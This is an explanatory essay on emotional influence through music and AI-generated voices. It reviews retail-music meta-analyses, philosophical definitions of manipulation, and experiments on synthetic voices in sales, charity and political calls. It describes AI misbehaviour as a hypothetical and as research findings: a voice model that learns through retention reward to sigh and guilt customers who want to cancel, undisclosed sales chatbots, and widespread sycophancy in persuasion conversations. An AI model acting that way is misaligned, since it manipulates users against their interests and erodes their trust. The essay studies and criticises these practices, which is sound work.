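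It is not well established that brain rhythms follow binaural beats. Of the 14 studies that Ruth Maria Ingendoh and colleagues (2023) reviewed, five supported the claim, eight contradicted it and one had mixed results. An earlier meta-analysis by Miguel Garcia-Argibay and colleagues (2019) found that the beats had a moderate average effect on memory, attention, anxiety and pain (g = 0.45). The beats may reduce anxiety through some other mechanism, or listeners may have felt less anxious because they expected to. Binaural beats need a separate signal for each ear, so they would not work on an ordinary phone call.

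Infrasound is sound below about 20 hertz, which most people can't hear unless it is very loud. In 2003 Richard Wiseman, Sarah Angliss and colleagues added a 17-hertz tone to some pieces at a London concert. The audience reported about 22% more odd sensations, such as chills or unease, during those pieces. Christopher French and colleagues (2009) tried to build a "haunted" room with infrasound and magnetic fields, but the strange experiences of their 79 visitors did not depend on whether the equipment was on. French and colleagues thought suggestion was the most likely cause, since they had warned visitors that they might feel something unusual. Phone and laptop speakers can't produce strong sound at 17 hertz, so infrasound is more of a concern in buildings than in apps.

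### Size, publication bias and fit

Meta-analyses give a better idea of the usual effect of music than the famous experiments do. Garlin and Owen (2006), in *Setting the tone with the tune*, combined 148 effects from 32 studies of shops and similar places. They found small to moderate effects on spending, on how long people stayed and on how they felt. Roschk, Loureiro and Breitsohl, in *Calibrating 30 years of experimental research*, compared music with no music and published separate estimates for four outcomes in 2017:

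| Outcome | Effects combined | r | 95% confidence interval | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal | 11 | 0.042 | −0.021 to 0.106 | 0.08 |
| Pleasure | 12 | 0.098 | 0.043 to 0.153 | 0.20 |
| Intention to buy or return, or actual spending | 19 | 0.130 | 0.078 to 0.181 | 0.26 |
| Satisfaction with the visit | 5 | 0.226 | 0.170 to 0.282 | 0.46 |

Here r is a correlation, which is 0 if music makes no difference and 1 if it fully determines the outcome. The last column gives d = 2r / √(1 − r²). At a d of 0.26, the average customer with music is more inclined to buy than about 60% of customers without it. Music had no reliable effect on arousal, perhaps because quiet music makes little difference in a noisy shop.

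Music affected customers' intentions more in service businesses (r = 0.200), such as restaurants and banks, than in shops (r = 0.112). Roschk and colleagues suggest that people rely more on the surroundings when they have no goods to inspect. A customer on the phone to a subscription company has even less to inspect, though the meta-analysis did not cover phone calls.

These averages are probably too high, because journals more readily publish experiments that find an effect. Roschk and colleagues could find only two unpublished papers to set beside 64 published ones. The 19 effects on intentions came from samples averaging 164 people. With 82 people in each of two groups, an experiment reaches statistical significance only if it measures a d of about 0.31 or more. If the true d is 0.26, only about 39% of experiments that size will reach significance, and those that do will all overestimate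 the effect. If the other 61% go unpublished, the published average will be too high.

Roschk and colleagues checked for publication bias by calculating how many missing studies with no effect would make the result on intentions non-significant. It would take 314, well above the usual threshold of 105. This makes it more likely that there is an effect, but doesn't help much in estimating its size. The calculation also assumes that the missing studies found no effect on average. If some of them found that music put customers off, fewer missing studies would be enough to make the result non-significant.

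The most reliable finding is therefore that pleasant music makes a place slightly more pleasant and people slightly more willing to spend. Results from the Swedish supermarkets suggest that it can raise spending by 10% on some days. Slow music may add to this effect, but the large Dutch experiment suggests that any general effect of tempo is small. Repeated experiments have found that slot-machine sounds mislead players, though most of these experiments came from a single research group.

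Fit matters most when music works by association. Roschk and colleagues report that earlier studies consistently found stronger effects when music suited the shop or its goods, and that unsuitable music could do harm, but they had too few comparable studies to calculate the size of the difference. The wine experiment is the clearest example. Shoppers bought 28 more bottles of French wine when French music played than when German music did, but 14 fewer bottles of German wine, so lost German sales offset half of the gain. A shop that stocks both therefore benefits less from such music than a French winemaker would.

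## When emotional influence through sound is manipulation

Accordion music led shoppers to buy French wine, and most of them didn't realise it had affected them. This doesn't show that the shop manipulated them, since a friend's good advice can change a purchase just as much. Philosophers have proposed several definitions to distinguish manipulation from other influence, but these conflict on some of the most likely uses of AI-generated sound.

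### Persuasion, coercion, deception and nudging

Suppose a company wants to keep a customer who is about to cancel. It could use rational persuasion, giving reasons the customer can assess, such as a list of features they haven't tried. It could use coercion, leaving the customer only one acceptable option, for example by threatening to publish their private messages. It could deceive the customer by causing a false belief, such as that they will lose their files. It could also nudge them, a term Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced for subtle, non-coercive influences that help people choose better, such as placing the healthiest food in a cafeteria at eye level. Companies can use the same techniques for their own ends.

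*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats deception as a special case of manipulation, because people can also manipulate others with the truth. For example, someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane could tell them about real recent crashes. Coercion is less like manipulation, since a coerced person still reasons well and gives in because the threat makes that the sensible choice.

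Nudges are harder to classify. Their defenders point out that choices have to be presented somehow, as a cafeteria has to put some food at eye level. Voice designers could make the same defence, because speech always has some tone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), revised in 2026, offers a counterexample. A man on a packed subway train can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a job rival off the train just as the doors close. Nor does the fact that a spoken cancellation notice needs some tone justify choosing one because it makes customers feel guilty.

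### Four accounts of manipulation

Many people describe manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. If this means influence that produces behaviour without any deliberation, as hypnosis and subliminal advertising do in the popular imagination, hardly anything would count as manipulation. Real subliminal tapes have no such power, and few other things do. A looser reading, on which manipulation is any influence that doesn't work by giving reasons, would include gruesome pictures of the dangers of smoking and even dressing up for a job interview.

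Several philosophers have therefore proposed that manipulators interfere with reasoning without bypassing it. In Massimo Renzo's version, the manipulator exploits a person's ability to act on reasons to make them respond to those reasons badly. A customer who hears a disappointed voice may still weigh the membership carefully, but guilt now counts in its favour. It is hard to say which reasons matter, because what is best for the customer, what the customer believes is best and what is morally right can all differ.

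Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. AI researchers often use a similar definition. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, describes manipulation as often covert and gives emotional framing as a way to influence people regardless of an argument's merits.

The main objection is that guilt trips and nagging are obvious to their targets, yet most people would call them manipulative. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reply that someone who recognises a guilt trip either can't resist it, and so has been coerced, or can resist it but gives in for a bad reason. Their reply keeps the definition simple, but it implies that a salesman who openly sulks until a customer gives in hasn't manipulated the customer.

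*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) treats manipulation as a kind of trickery that is broader than deception. On this account, beliefs should be true, attention should go to what is relevant, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of such ideals. Inducing undeserved guilt is therefore manipulative even if everything the manipulator says is true. Philosophers disagree about whether the guilt must actually be undeserved or the manipulator only has to think it is. Nagging and peer pressure are also a problem for this account, because the target may end up with no false belief or unsuitable emotion, only a wish to be left alone.

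Manipulation can also be pressure that is too weak to be coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986) imagined a doctor who makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best choice but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. A disappointed voice could pressure a customer in the same way. Most philosophers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation, so their account doesn't need to explain hidden influences.

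According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle tried to unify these accounts in 2025 by arguing that manipulation always works by causing a mistake. Trickery gives people faulty beliefs or feelings, while pressure makes them act against their own better judgment. The same year, Shlomo Cohen argued that no definition will work. In his view, influences are more or less manipulative depending on how many typical features they have, such as exploiting a weakness or being hard to see through.

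### Whether all emotive music manipulates

Someone who thinks of manipulation as bypassing reason might argue as follows:

1. Manipulation bypasses reason.
2. Music gives no reasons.
3. Therefore, all emotive music manipulates.

The conclusion doesn't follow. Even if all manipulation bypasses reason, other things might bypass it too, just as all dogs are mammals but not all mammals are dogs. The argument also assumes that whatever gives no reasons must bypass reason. A valid version has to state both assumptions:

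1. Every influence that bypasses reason is manipulation.
2. Every influence that gives no reasons bypasses reason.
3. Emotive music influences people without giving them reasons.
4. Therefore, all emotive music manipulates.

People who define manipulation loosely, as any influence that doesn't give reasons, have to accept this conclusion. Under that definition, every lullaby would be manipulative, which is a good reason to reject it. On the strict definition, premise 2 is false. A customer who hears soft piano can still compare the membership's price with how often they use it, so the music hasn't bypassed their reason merely by offering no argument. Renzo would reject premise 1, because he thinks manipulators use people's reasoning instead of bypassing it.

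Defenders of the other accounts would reject premise 1 as well. On the trickery account, music manipulates only if it leaves the listener with an unsuitable feeling or a false belief, and a sad song at a funeral does neither. On the hidden-influence account, music does not manipulate listeners who know how it is affecting them, even if the effect has little to do with reason. On the pressure account, manipulation makes it unpleasant to refuse, and most music doesn't do that.

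Premise 3 is also doubtful. A melody can't state a reason, but it can help someone appreciate one. A person may know that thousands have lost their homes in a flood and feel nothing until a slow lament accompanies pictures of it. If the disaster deserves sorrow, the music has arguably helped the person respond to a reason they already had. Moral arguments often work this way. People applying the Golden Rule, for instance, imagine how it would feel to be treated as they treat others.

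### Six cases

The following verdicts are inferred from the definitions. Here, "bypassing reason" means interfering with reasoning, since the strict and loose versions of the phrase give the same answer in nearly every case.

| Case | Bypassing reason | Trickery | Pressure | Hidden influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A film score | No | No, if the feelings suit the story | No | No, because audiences expect music |
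| A lullaby for a baby | No | No | No | Unclear, because the baby can't know its purpose |
| A calming voice that the user asked for | No | No | No | No |
| Sad strings in a truthful charity appeal | Only if viewers misjudge the need | Only if the sadness is excessive | Only if refusing becomes unpleasant | Probably not |
| A sigh when the user cancels | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the user doesn't realise that the sigh is a tactic |
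| A shop whose music adapts to each customer | Probably | Only if the goods seem better than they are | No | Yes |

Whether a musical score is manipulative depends partly on context. Music that makes a fictional banker seem sinister is part of a film's entertainment, but the same music under documentary footage of a real banker could make viewers suspicious without evidence. That would be trickery, and viewers who are used to film music might not notice it.

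The lullaby is a problem for the hidden-influence account because a baby doesn't know that the singer wants it to sleep. Defenders of the account could avoid calling the singer a manipulator by saying that only people who can make decisions can be manipulated. This seems reasonable for babies, but it would be dangerous to exempt a product that talks to toddlers, who do make some decisions.

Most of the disagreement about the charity appeal is about facts. To judge the appeal, people who accept the trickery account need to know how bad the situation is and how sad the string music makes viewers. They could approve of the music in an appeal for famine relief and object to it in an appeal for a new clubhouse, even if both appeals contain only true statements.

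The accounts differ most sharply on the last two cases. The sigh involves both trickery and pressure, because it suggests disappointment that probably nobody feels and makes cancelling unpleasant. But it is easy to hear, and on the hidden-influence account, a customer who thinks "they're trying to make me feel bad" isn't being manipulated. In the adaptive shop, by contrast, nobody feels pressed to buy, and the music may be pleasant and make no false suggestion, but customers are unlikely to guess that a system chose the song for its effect on them.

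A policy based on only one of these accounts would leave a gap. A ban on hidden influence would let customers know what is affecting them but leave companies free to use obvious guilt trips. A ban on trickery and pressure would still allow a good deal of secret mood-setting.

### Criteria for telling the difference

In the easiest cases, emotional influence isn't manipulation because the person consented to it. A person who buys a ticket for a sad film, or asks a voice assistant to sound calm, has chosen the influence. Carroll and colleagues give the similar example of someone asking a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics. But consent covers only what the person agreed to. A user who asks for a calming voice at bedtime hasn't agreed to let it sell them a more expensive plan while they are drowsy. Influence without consent isn't necessarily manipulation, since people greet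 colleagues cheerfully without asking permission.

Awareness is hard to define because a listener might know that music is playing without knowing that it affects them, or know that it affects them without knowing that a company chose it for that purpose. *The shallow of your smile* (Guerouaou, Vaiva and Aucouturier, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which mock patients telephoned an emergency medical service, and those with more dominant voices got more urgent responses. The doctors could hear the voices but thought they were responding to more urgent medical problems.

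Carroll and colleagues use awareness to distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. They call an influence persuasion if people know about it and agree to it, and coercion if people know about it but don't agree. This definition of coercion is too broad. A customer who recognises that the sigh is meant to discourage them from cancelling, and resents it, can still cancel in a few seconds. The sigh hasn't coerced them, because it hasn't left them with only one acceptable option.

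Alarm is appropriate in a fire warning but not in a shampoo advertisement, because only in the warning does it fit the facts. However, a feeling can fit the facts even when the facts didn't cause it. The strings in a charity appeal may make viewers as sad as they ought to be, yet they would have sounded just as sad if the need had been trivial. Moti Gorin suggests that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. By that test, a charity that makes its music sadder only for worse disasters does better than one that uses the same sad music for everything.

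A good purpose may make emotional influence less wrong without making it less manipulative. If a voice uses guilt to keep a smoker from buying cigarettes, the smoker might reasonably have preferred to hear reasons. Still, a company that profits when customers stay has a motive to ignore their interests, so its choice of voice deserves more suspicion than a friend's.

The remaining criterion is whether the influence still works after it is disclosed. A film score would still work if a caption explained that the composer wanted to make people cry. A mood that customers mistake for a judgment of a product might stop influencing them, because people sometimes discount a feeling once they know its cause. Alan Strudler thought an influence is manipulative if it works only because the person is unaware of it.

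Disclosure works against tricks of this kind but not against others. An open guilt trip can still work, and so can a confident voice, as Van Zant and Berger found. Disclosure may do especially little to weaken negative emotions. In *Deepfake smiles matter less*, pictures of smiling faces had less emotional effect when people believed that AI had generated them, but angry faces kept their effect. If synthetic voices work the same way, telling customers that a voice is artificial would protect them less from an angry tone than from a friendly one.

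A more useful test may be whether people would approve of an influence once they understood it. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users in advance how they would like a system to affect them, then asking again after the change. The company with the sighing voice could ask, "Would you like us to sound hurt if you leave?", and few customers would say yes. Approval afterwards is weaker evidence, because the influence may have changed what the person approves of.

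These criteria work better together than separately. Sound is most clearly manipulative when someone uses it to steer a decision without the listener's agreement, and it works by escaping notice, arousing a feeling that the facts don't support, or making refusal unpleasant. Unlike a lullaby, the sad piano under the cancellation notice is meant to steer a decision, and it relies on a sadness that has nothing to do with whether the membership is worth keeping.

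### What people accept in altered voices

Guerouaou and colleagues asked 303 residents of France, most of them university students, about an imaginary device that changes the emotion in voices. Each participant rated 12 uses of the device on a scale from 1 (totally unacceptable) to 9 (totally acceptable). In some scenarios, the device changed how the user sounded to others, as when it made a waiter sound more cheerful to earn bigger tips. In others, it changed how other people sounded to the user, as when it made angry customers sound less angry to call-centre workers. In a third type, users heard their own voices altered.

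| Use of the device | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Everyone involved knows about it | 6.49 |
| The user hides it from the people they talk to | 6.08 |
| A doctor or coach hides it from the user | 3.3 |

Participants preferred treatment (6.7) to self-improvement (6.2), and reducing anxiety (6.8) to adding a smile (6.3). Their answers were almost the same whether the scenario cast them as the user or as someone the user was talking to.

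On the hidden-influence account, secretly altering one's voice to get bigger tips is a clear case of manipulation, but most participants didn't seem to mind the secrecy. They may have seen it as an extension of ordinary self-presentation, like make-up or a brave face. They objected strongly only when the secrecy took away users' control over their own voices or hearing. Such cases resemble the experiment by Aucouturier and colleagues in which software secretly changed people's moods by altering the voices they heard as their own.

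The results don't show that the public would accept a company's sighing voice. Half of the scenarios involved medical treatment, and in all of them the device served the person who used it. Participants were also told that hiding the device could make it up to 70% more effective, which gave them a reason to approve. Their average age was about 26, and those more familiar with science fiction were more accepting, so an older sample might have been stricter. The study lists a company, Alta Voce, among its affiliations. Even a representative survey would show only what people accept, which may not be what is right.

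### Music as a support that others can exploit

People often use music to manage their own feelings, and this can give other people influence over them. In *Scaffoldings of the affective mind*, Colombetti and Krueger use the term "scaffolding" for the objects and people that support a person's feelings. Someone might rely on one playlist to get through a workout and another to calm down after work. A support counts as scaffolding only if the person trusts it, relies on it habitually and has fitted it to their own needs.

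Krueger, in *Music as affective scaffolding*, argues that listeners hand over some of the work of regulating their emotions to music. At a funeral, slow hymns help mourners feel and express grief, and at some African American Baptist funerals, faster hymns then lead them into celebration. The mourners take part willingly, but people can also lose control of their feelings to music that somebody else has chosen. In Krueger's most extreme example, the American military played very loud music to detainees for hours or days at a time. One prisoner said that when the music stopped, it was as if a beating had stopped.

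The torture cases show that people can't easily shut sound out, but they are poor evidence about manipulation because the music was loud enough to be a physical assault and the prisoners knew who was playing it. Shop music is closer to what an AI product might do, and Krueger cites it as influence that people may not notice.

Slaby (2016), in *Mind Invasion*, criticizes philosophers for mostly discussing people who choose a tool to improve their own feelings, an approach he calls the user/resource model. It leaves out what he calls mind invasion, in which a workplace or other social setting shapes people's feelings to suit its own goals, often against their earlier inclinations and to their long-term harm. A new intern, for example, learns when to show enthusiasm and when to hide fear, and a few years later the company's emotional style feels natural. *Situated Affectivity and Mind Shaping*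 (2023) also treats the user/resource model and mind invasion as fundamentally different.

A single AI product could fit both models. Suppose a man chooses a synthetic voice to help him fall asleep every night, and it works. A year later, the company starts giving the voice a slightly anxious tone whenever his subscription is about to expire. He is less likely to question this voice than a stranger's, because he has learned to relax when he hears it. His original consent was genuine, but it doesn't cover the new use.

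Slaby's argument also makes approval a less reliable test. He thinks a social setting should deserve the considered approval of the people it affects, but he also argues that such settings help shape those people. An employee who has worked for years in a relentlessly cheerful office may sincerely endorse it. It would therefore be better to ask people whether they approve of a voice before they start using it daily, or to ask them again after a few weeks without it.

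### Manipulation without intention

In the cases so far, somebody chose the sound for its effect, but a voice model might learn to sigh at customers without anyone asking for it. Suppose a company trains a model by rewarding it for each caller who keeps their subscription. Of every 1,000 callers who hear a level voice, 300 stay, and of every 1,000 who hear a sigh, 330 stay. Replies with a sigh earn 10% more reward on average, so training makes sighs more likely. The designers might see only that the new model retains more customers.

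Carroll and colleagues ask how to describe cases like this. They discuss four features that a definition of manipulation could include:

- Incentive: influencing people increases the reward that the system gets in training.
- Intent: the system acts as if it were planning how its behaviour will affect some goal.
- Covertness: people don't know how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: the influence leaves people worse off.

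The subscription model has an incentive to cause guilt if its tone can make the customer feel guilty and that guilt can increase its reward. An incentive isn't proof of manipulation, because a model may never learn the tactic. A badly trained model may also sigh at random, and any guilt this caused would be accidental.

Intent would distinguish an accident from a tactic. Carroll and colleagues use the word to mean that a system reliably does what serves its goal, without implying that it has conscious aims, and they review several ways to define this more precisely. Under Hal Ashton's definition, a system intends a result if it had other options, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The subscription model had other tones available, and it benefits when callers stay. If it also receives a signal when they do, only foresight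 remains to be established. Foresight is hard to establish because researchers would need to find out what the model predicts about its callers, and it may not represent anything that corresponds to guilt.

A related test is whether the model changes its tone when that tone stops working. If sighs stopped keeping customers and the model switched to a tone that did, this would suggest that the sighs had been a means of keeping them. If it went on sighing, it might only be imitating sad speech in its training data.

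Philosophers have offered several answers to whether such a system can manipulate:

| Position | Verdict on the model that learned to sigh |
|---|---|
| Manipulation requires no intention | It manipulates customers |
| Manipulation requires a conscious intention | It doesn't, whatever the effect on customers |
| Technology can manipulate in a looser sense | Its influence is manipulation-like |
| Manipulation is careless influence | It does if it operates without regard for whether customers have a good reason to stay |

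Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum take the second position and require that somebody intends the influence to be hidden. But a strict intent requirement is hard to defend even when the manipulator is human. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, and Joan seems manipulative even though she has no conscious plan to cause guilt. Marcia Baron argues that aiming to get one's way and being reckless about the means is enough for manipulation.

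Michael Klenk's view that manipulation is careless influence suits AI products particularly well because it doesn't depend on what, if anything, goes on in the model's mind. It also applies to a common business practice. A company that tests 50 voices and keeps whichever retains the most subscribers, without asking why it works, is careless about whether customers stay for good reasons. But the view needs a limit, because a songwriter who wants to move people may also give little thought to their reasons for being moved.

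A customer who stays out of guilt after hearing an AI voice sigh is affected the same way whether a marketer or a training process chose the sigh. Intention matters more for blame. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of systems whose behaviour they didn't foresee, and a company that rewards a model for keeping customers has good reason to foresee that the model might learn to make leaving unpleasant.

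## Experiments with AI-generated voices and music

A model trained to keep subscribers will learn to use emotional sounds, such as sighs, only if they help keep them. Most of the evidence that such sounds might work comes from human speakers and composers, or from software that alters human recordings. Researchers have since run a fair number of experiments with synthetic voices and a few with AI-generated music. The experiments that vary emotional tone most directly tend to be small, while most of the largest ones compare something else, such as male and female voices, or let the words change along with the tone.

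### Hearing emotion in a synthetic voice

Listeners have to pick up a voice's tone, consciously or not, before it can influence them. In *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether listeners could do this before running their main experiment. They used a commercial Chinese speech engine to make female Mandarin voices sound authoritative, friendly, emotional, urgent or uncertain, and asked 24 people to tell these styles and a neutral voice apart. The listeners were right 72.2% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. On the index π used by Juslin and Laukka, which adjusts for the number of answer choices, this is 0.93, slightly above the average of 0.90 for listeners judging emotion in human speech from their own culture. The comparison is loose, because "authoritative" isn't an emotion in the usual sense.

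The same listeners were poor at judging how strong a style was. Each style had a normal and an exaggerated version, and they identified the right one only 55.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A company could probably make a voice somewhat more urgent without customers noticing the increase, even if they noticed that it sounded urgent.

Listeners also find it hard to tell good voice clones from human voices. Nadine Lavan and colleagues (2025) played people short clips of human and AI voices and asked which were human. Listeners judged 62% of the real voices to be human, compared with 58% of the voices cloned from a particular person and 41% of the AI voices not modelled on anyone in particular. They also rated the AI voices as more dominant than the human ones.

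Voice cloning lets a company choose who its assistant sounds like. The University of Cincinnati's *AI can clone your voice. Why that's powerful — and dangerous* (2026) presents research linking voices similar to the listener's own to greater persuasion. A company that records its calls would have enough speech from most customers to imitate their voices, at least roughly.

### Five voice styles in Mandarin

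For their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues recruited 36 people with an average age of 22.6 through snowball sampling, in which participants bring in people they know. The participants used a website that imitated voice shopping and voice question-answering. In some tasks, they chose between options while hearing a voice meant to steer them towards one. In the question-answering version, that option was false, so participants who were persuaded by the voice were misinformed.

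The authoritative voice had the largest effect:

| Option the voice was steering people towards | Neutral voice | Authoritative voice | Exaggerated authoritative voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A particular product | 2.9% chose it | 35.3% | 61.7% |
| A false answer | 22.7% chose it | 77.3% | 76.4% |

On average, the exaggerated version was about two semitones lower than the neutral voice and 15% slower.

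The paper's abstract describes the change in shopping as "+2027.6%". That figure is the increase divided by the starting value:

(61.7 − 2.9) / 2.9 ≈ 20.28, or about 2,028%.

The false answer gained 54.6 percentage points, almost as many as the product's 58.8, but its relative increase was only 240.5% because it started from 22.7%. Even a small change can produce a large percentage increase when the starting figure is close to zero.

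The starting value may also represent a single person, since the three shopping percentages match 1, 12 and 21 people out of 34. If one more person had chosen the product when they heard the neutral voice, the headline increase would have fallen from about 2,000% to 950%. If nobody had, it would have been impossible to calculate. With one person in 34, the true rate for the neutral voice could be from about 0.1% to 15%, and at 15% the increase would be roughly 300%.

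The difference in percentage points is more stable. If the counts are right and the two conditions are treated as separate groups, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 40 to 75 points, so chance alone is a poor explanation. But the sample provides little evidence about older people, who may have more experience of sales calls, or about anyone spending their own money. If the way the voice presented an option made it stand out, participants may also have guessed that the experimenters wanted them to choose it, as Kellaris and Cox's students did with the pens.

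The other styles had smaller and less consistent effects. In a second set of tasks, people rated on seven-point scales how inclined they were to buy a product, or how far they trusted a false claim:

| Voice style | Intention to buy (neutral → styled) | Trust in the claim (neutral → styled) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional | 3.12 → 3.76 | 4.97 → 5.20 |
| Friendly | 2.88 → 3.23 | 4.91 → 4.42 |
| Urgent | 3.50 → 3.74 | 4.78 → 3.85 |

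The urgent and friendly voices made people trust the claims less. One participant thought the friendly voice was too casual for the subject, and another said that urgency motivated them at first but made them resist when it became too intense. When the urgent voice was exaggerated, intention to buy fell to 3.24, below its starting level.

The first column of ratings also shows how noisy the data are. The neutral voice should have had about the same effect in all three rows, but its averages range from 2.88 to 3.50. That 0.62-point gap is almost as large as the emotional voice's entire effect on shopping (0.64). The strength of the style had no statistically reliable overall effect on intention to buy.

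Zhang and colleagues also changed the texts slightly to suit the voices, since a stern voice sounds odd reading chatty text. Some of the effect may therefore come from the wording.

After the experiment, participants could name the voice styles 76.1% of the time, but they had not found them suspicious. The few who noticed the voice changing thought it was an ordinary feature of voice shopping or news reading.

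A larger experiment supports the general finding, but not the size of the effect. In *Impact of Voice Fidelity on Decision Making*, Mateusz Dubiel, Anastasia Sergeeva and Luis Leiva (2024) had 101 people choose between options presented by different synthetic voices. The voices differed in how they were made, how fast they spoke and how much their pitch varied. These qualities affected people's choices independently of the options themselves, and voices that people found engaging and easy to understand had more influence.

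### Charity appeals and sales calls

Fotis Efthymiou and Christian Hildebrand (2024) came closer to testing the disappointed voice in the cancellation example. In *Empathy by Design*, they gave an AI agent's voice a slight tremble. People thought the agent sounded more vulnerable, felt more concern for it and became more willing to donate to charity. The researchers then ran online advertisements for a charity, and the trembling voice attracted more clicks.

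This is some of the best evidence that synthetic emotion can affect behaviour through what listeners feel. It also fits the trickery account of manipulation, because listeners were concerned about a vulnerability that the software presumably didn't have. But clicking takes little effort, and a charity's audience may be unusually ready to sympathise. A trembling voice that works in an appeal for donations might seem out of place in a call about broadband.

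Companies have tested voices on far more people than universities can usually recruit. *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports five randomized field experiments with 123,946 chatbot calls. Gentle and stern tones worked better than a coquettish one. The apparent age of the voice made no overall difference, and its gender mattered only in combination with tone. Plain statements worked better than questions.

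No voice was best for everyone. The effects depended on the customer's gender, the price of the product, the type of city and whether the call came on a weekday or at the weekend. A company with enough calls could therefore gain by matching voices to customers, as the adaptive shop does with its music.

These effects may still be small. The experiments averaged about 25,000 calls each. If a company splits that many calls between two voices and about 10% of customers say yes, a difference of only 0.75 percentage points would be statistically significant. A gain of that size would interest a sales department, but more than 99% of customers would have done the same thing with either voice, assuming the more successful voice put no one off.

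*Does Bot Gender Matter?* analyses debt-collection calls made by AI voicebots and finds that female voices raised the odds of a positive repayment intention by 28.3%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if half of the borrowers promised to pay a male voice, about 56% would promise to pay a female one. The difference was larger on weekdays and with initially uncooperative borrowers. The researchers attribute it to female voices reducing the tension of the call. However, borrowers who say they intend to repay may not do so.

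### Political persuasion by phone

Political experiments have used larger samples than most laboratory studies of voice, but they have paid less attention to emotion. OpenAI ran one of the first in 2024, before it released GPT-4o's voice mode. It surveyed more than 3,800 people in American states where the Senate race was not close. Participants either listened to a recorded message from the AI or a human, or had a conversation with one of them. OpenAI then measured how far their party preferences had shifted.

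The AI was less persuasive than the humans. Its recorded clips had 78% of the effect of human clips, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of human conversations. When OpenAI surveyed participants again a week later, the AI's effect had almost disappeared, at 0.8% for conversations and −0.72% for clips. Participants heard clips arguing the other side only after this second survey, so those clips can't explain the fade.

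OpenAI classified the voice mode as a low risk for persuasion and GPT-4o's text as marginally medium. These ratings don't show that speech was less persuasive than writing, because the text tests used different methods and asked about different opinions. Outside experts hired by OpenAI to look for problems worried that false information might be more persuasive in audio, especially if someone told the model to speak emotively. The voice test didn't settle this, because it compared an AI with a person rather than an emotive reading with a flat reading of the same message.

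In 2025, researchers used GPT-4o, now an old model, for the largest published experiment on political phone calls. Dolan's *Researchers used AI phone calls* (2026) reports that a team led by Ethan Busby of Brigham Young University recruited about 4,300 American adults. Half were assigned to discuss spending on national defence and half to discuss aid to the poor. An AI agent phoned each of them and tried to persuade them to change their view. The results appeared in *PNAS* in 2026.

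Busby's team wanted to know why earlier studies had often found women less politically persuasive than men. Listeners might take a woman's voice less seriously, or women might argue in a different style. A human speaker can't easily change one without the other, but an AI system can. According to Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper's account of the experiment, software transcribed what the person said, GPT-4o wrote a reply and one of 14 synthetic voices read it out. GPT-4o had the same instructions whichever voice was used. The wording still varied from call to call, but these differences should even out over thousands of randomly assigned calls.

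The calls lasted two or three minutes and, on average, moved people towards the position the AI argued for. Male and female voices were about equally persuasive. Women changed their minds more than men did, and people changed their minds more about defence than about aid.

With 4,300 people split equally between two groups, the standard error of the difference is about 0.03 standard deviations, so the experiment would have had about a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. The result is a little less certain than this, because the team compared 14 particular voices, and a different 14 might have produced a different result.

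There may be an exception. *The Sound of Persuasion*, the researchers' own summary, describes "important penalties" for female voices, but not male ones, that took positions at odds with gender stereotypes. Век calls the same penalty small and notes that it came from an exploratory subgroup analysis. When many subgroups are compared, some will differ by chance, so this result needs to be tested in a new experiment.

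The finding about gender conflicts less with the debt-collection result than it may seem to. A voice that calms an angry borrower has an advantage it wouldn't have in a polite conversation about defence spending. Neither result shows whether emotional tone matters, since a man's voice can sound as disappointed as a woman's.

A longer conversation gives a voice more time to persuade someone. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had British adults talk to GPT-4o about feminism for an average of ten minutes. The researchers told the model to maintain that feminism had gone too far or that it had not gone far enough, or gave it no position. The study had 616 participants, including a control group who recorded their own views without talking to an AI.

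People's opinions shifted towards whichever position the model defended, and shifted further when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough. They also shifted towards that view when the model had no assigned position. In every condition, the model was told only to maintain its view if it could, not to persuade.

The experiment also measured sycophancy, the habit of flattering people and avoiding disagreement, and found it in almost all of the conversations. Sycophancy affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with whether they changed their minds. This may mean that warmth makes an AI pleasant without making it persuasive, but the experiment could easily have missed a real effect because there were so few non-sycophantic conversations for comparison.

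The measure also left out how the voice sounded. Frantzi and colleagues had another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge sycophancy from the transcripts, where a sympathetic murmur or a hurt pause would hardly have shown up. All the conversations used the same text-to-speech model, and the researchers did not vary its tone.

### When people know the caller is a machine

Customers may respond less to a voice if they know it belongs to a machine. *Machines vs. Humans*, from 2019, describes a field experiment in which chatbots and human workers made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot disclosed what it was before the conversation began, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

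If 10% of customers bought from the undisclosed chatbot, about 2% would buy from the disclosed one. Disclosure may have reduced purchases mainly by making people hang up or stop listening. If so, it kept them from good offers as well as bad ones, and the drop in purchases wouldn't show that they resisted the voice's tone.

People may react less strongly now that so many talk to AI every week. Busby's participants knew beforehand that they would be dealing with an AI, though the caller didn't repeat this, and they still changed their views. But they had signed up for a paid study, whereas the customers in the sales experiment had no particular reason to stay on the line.

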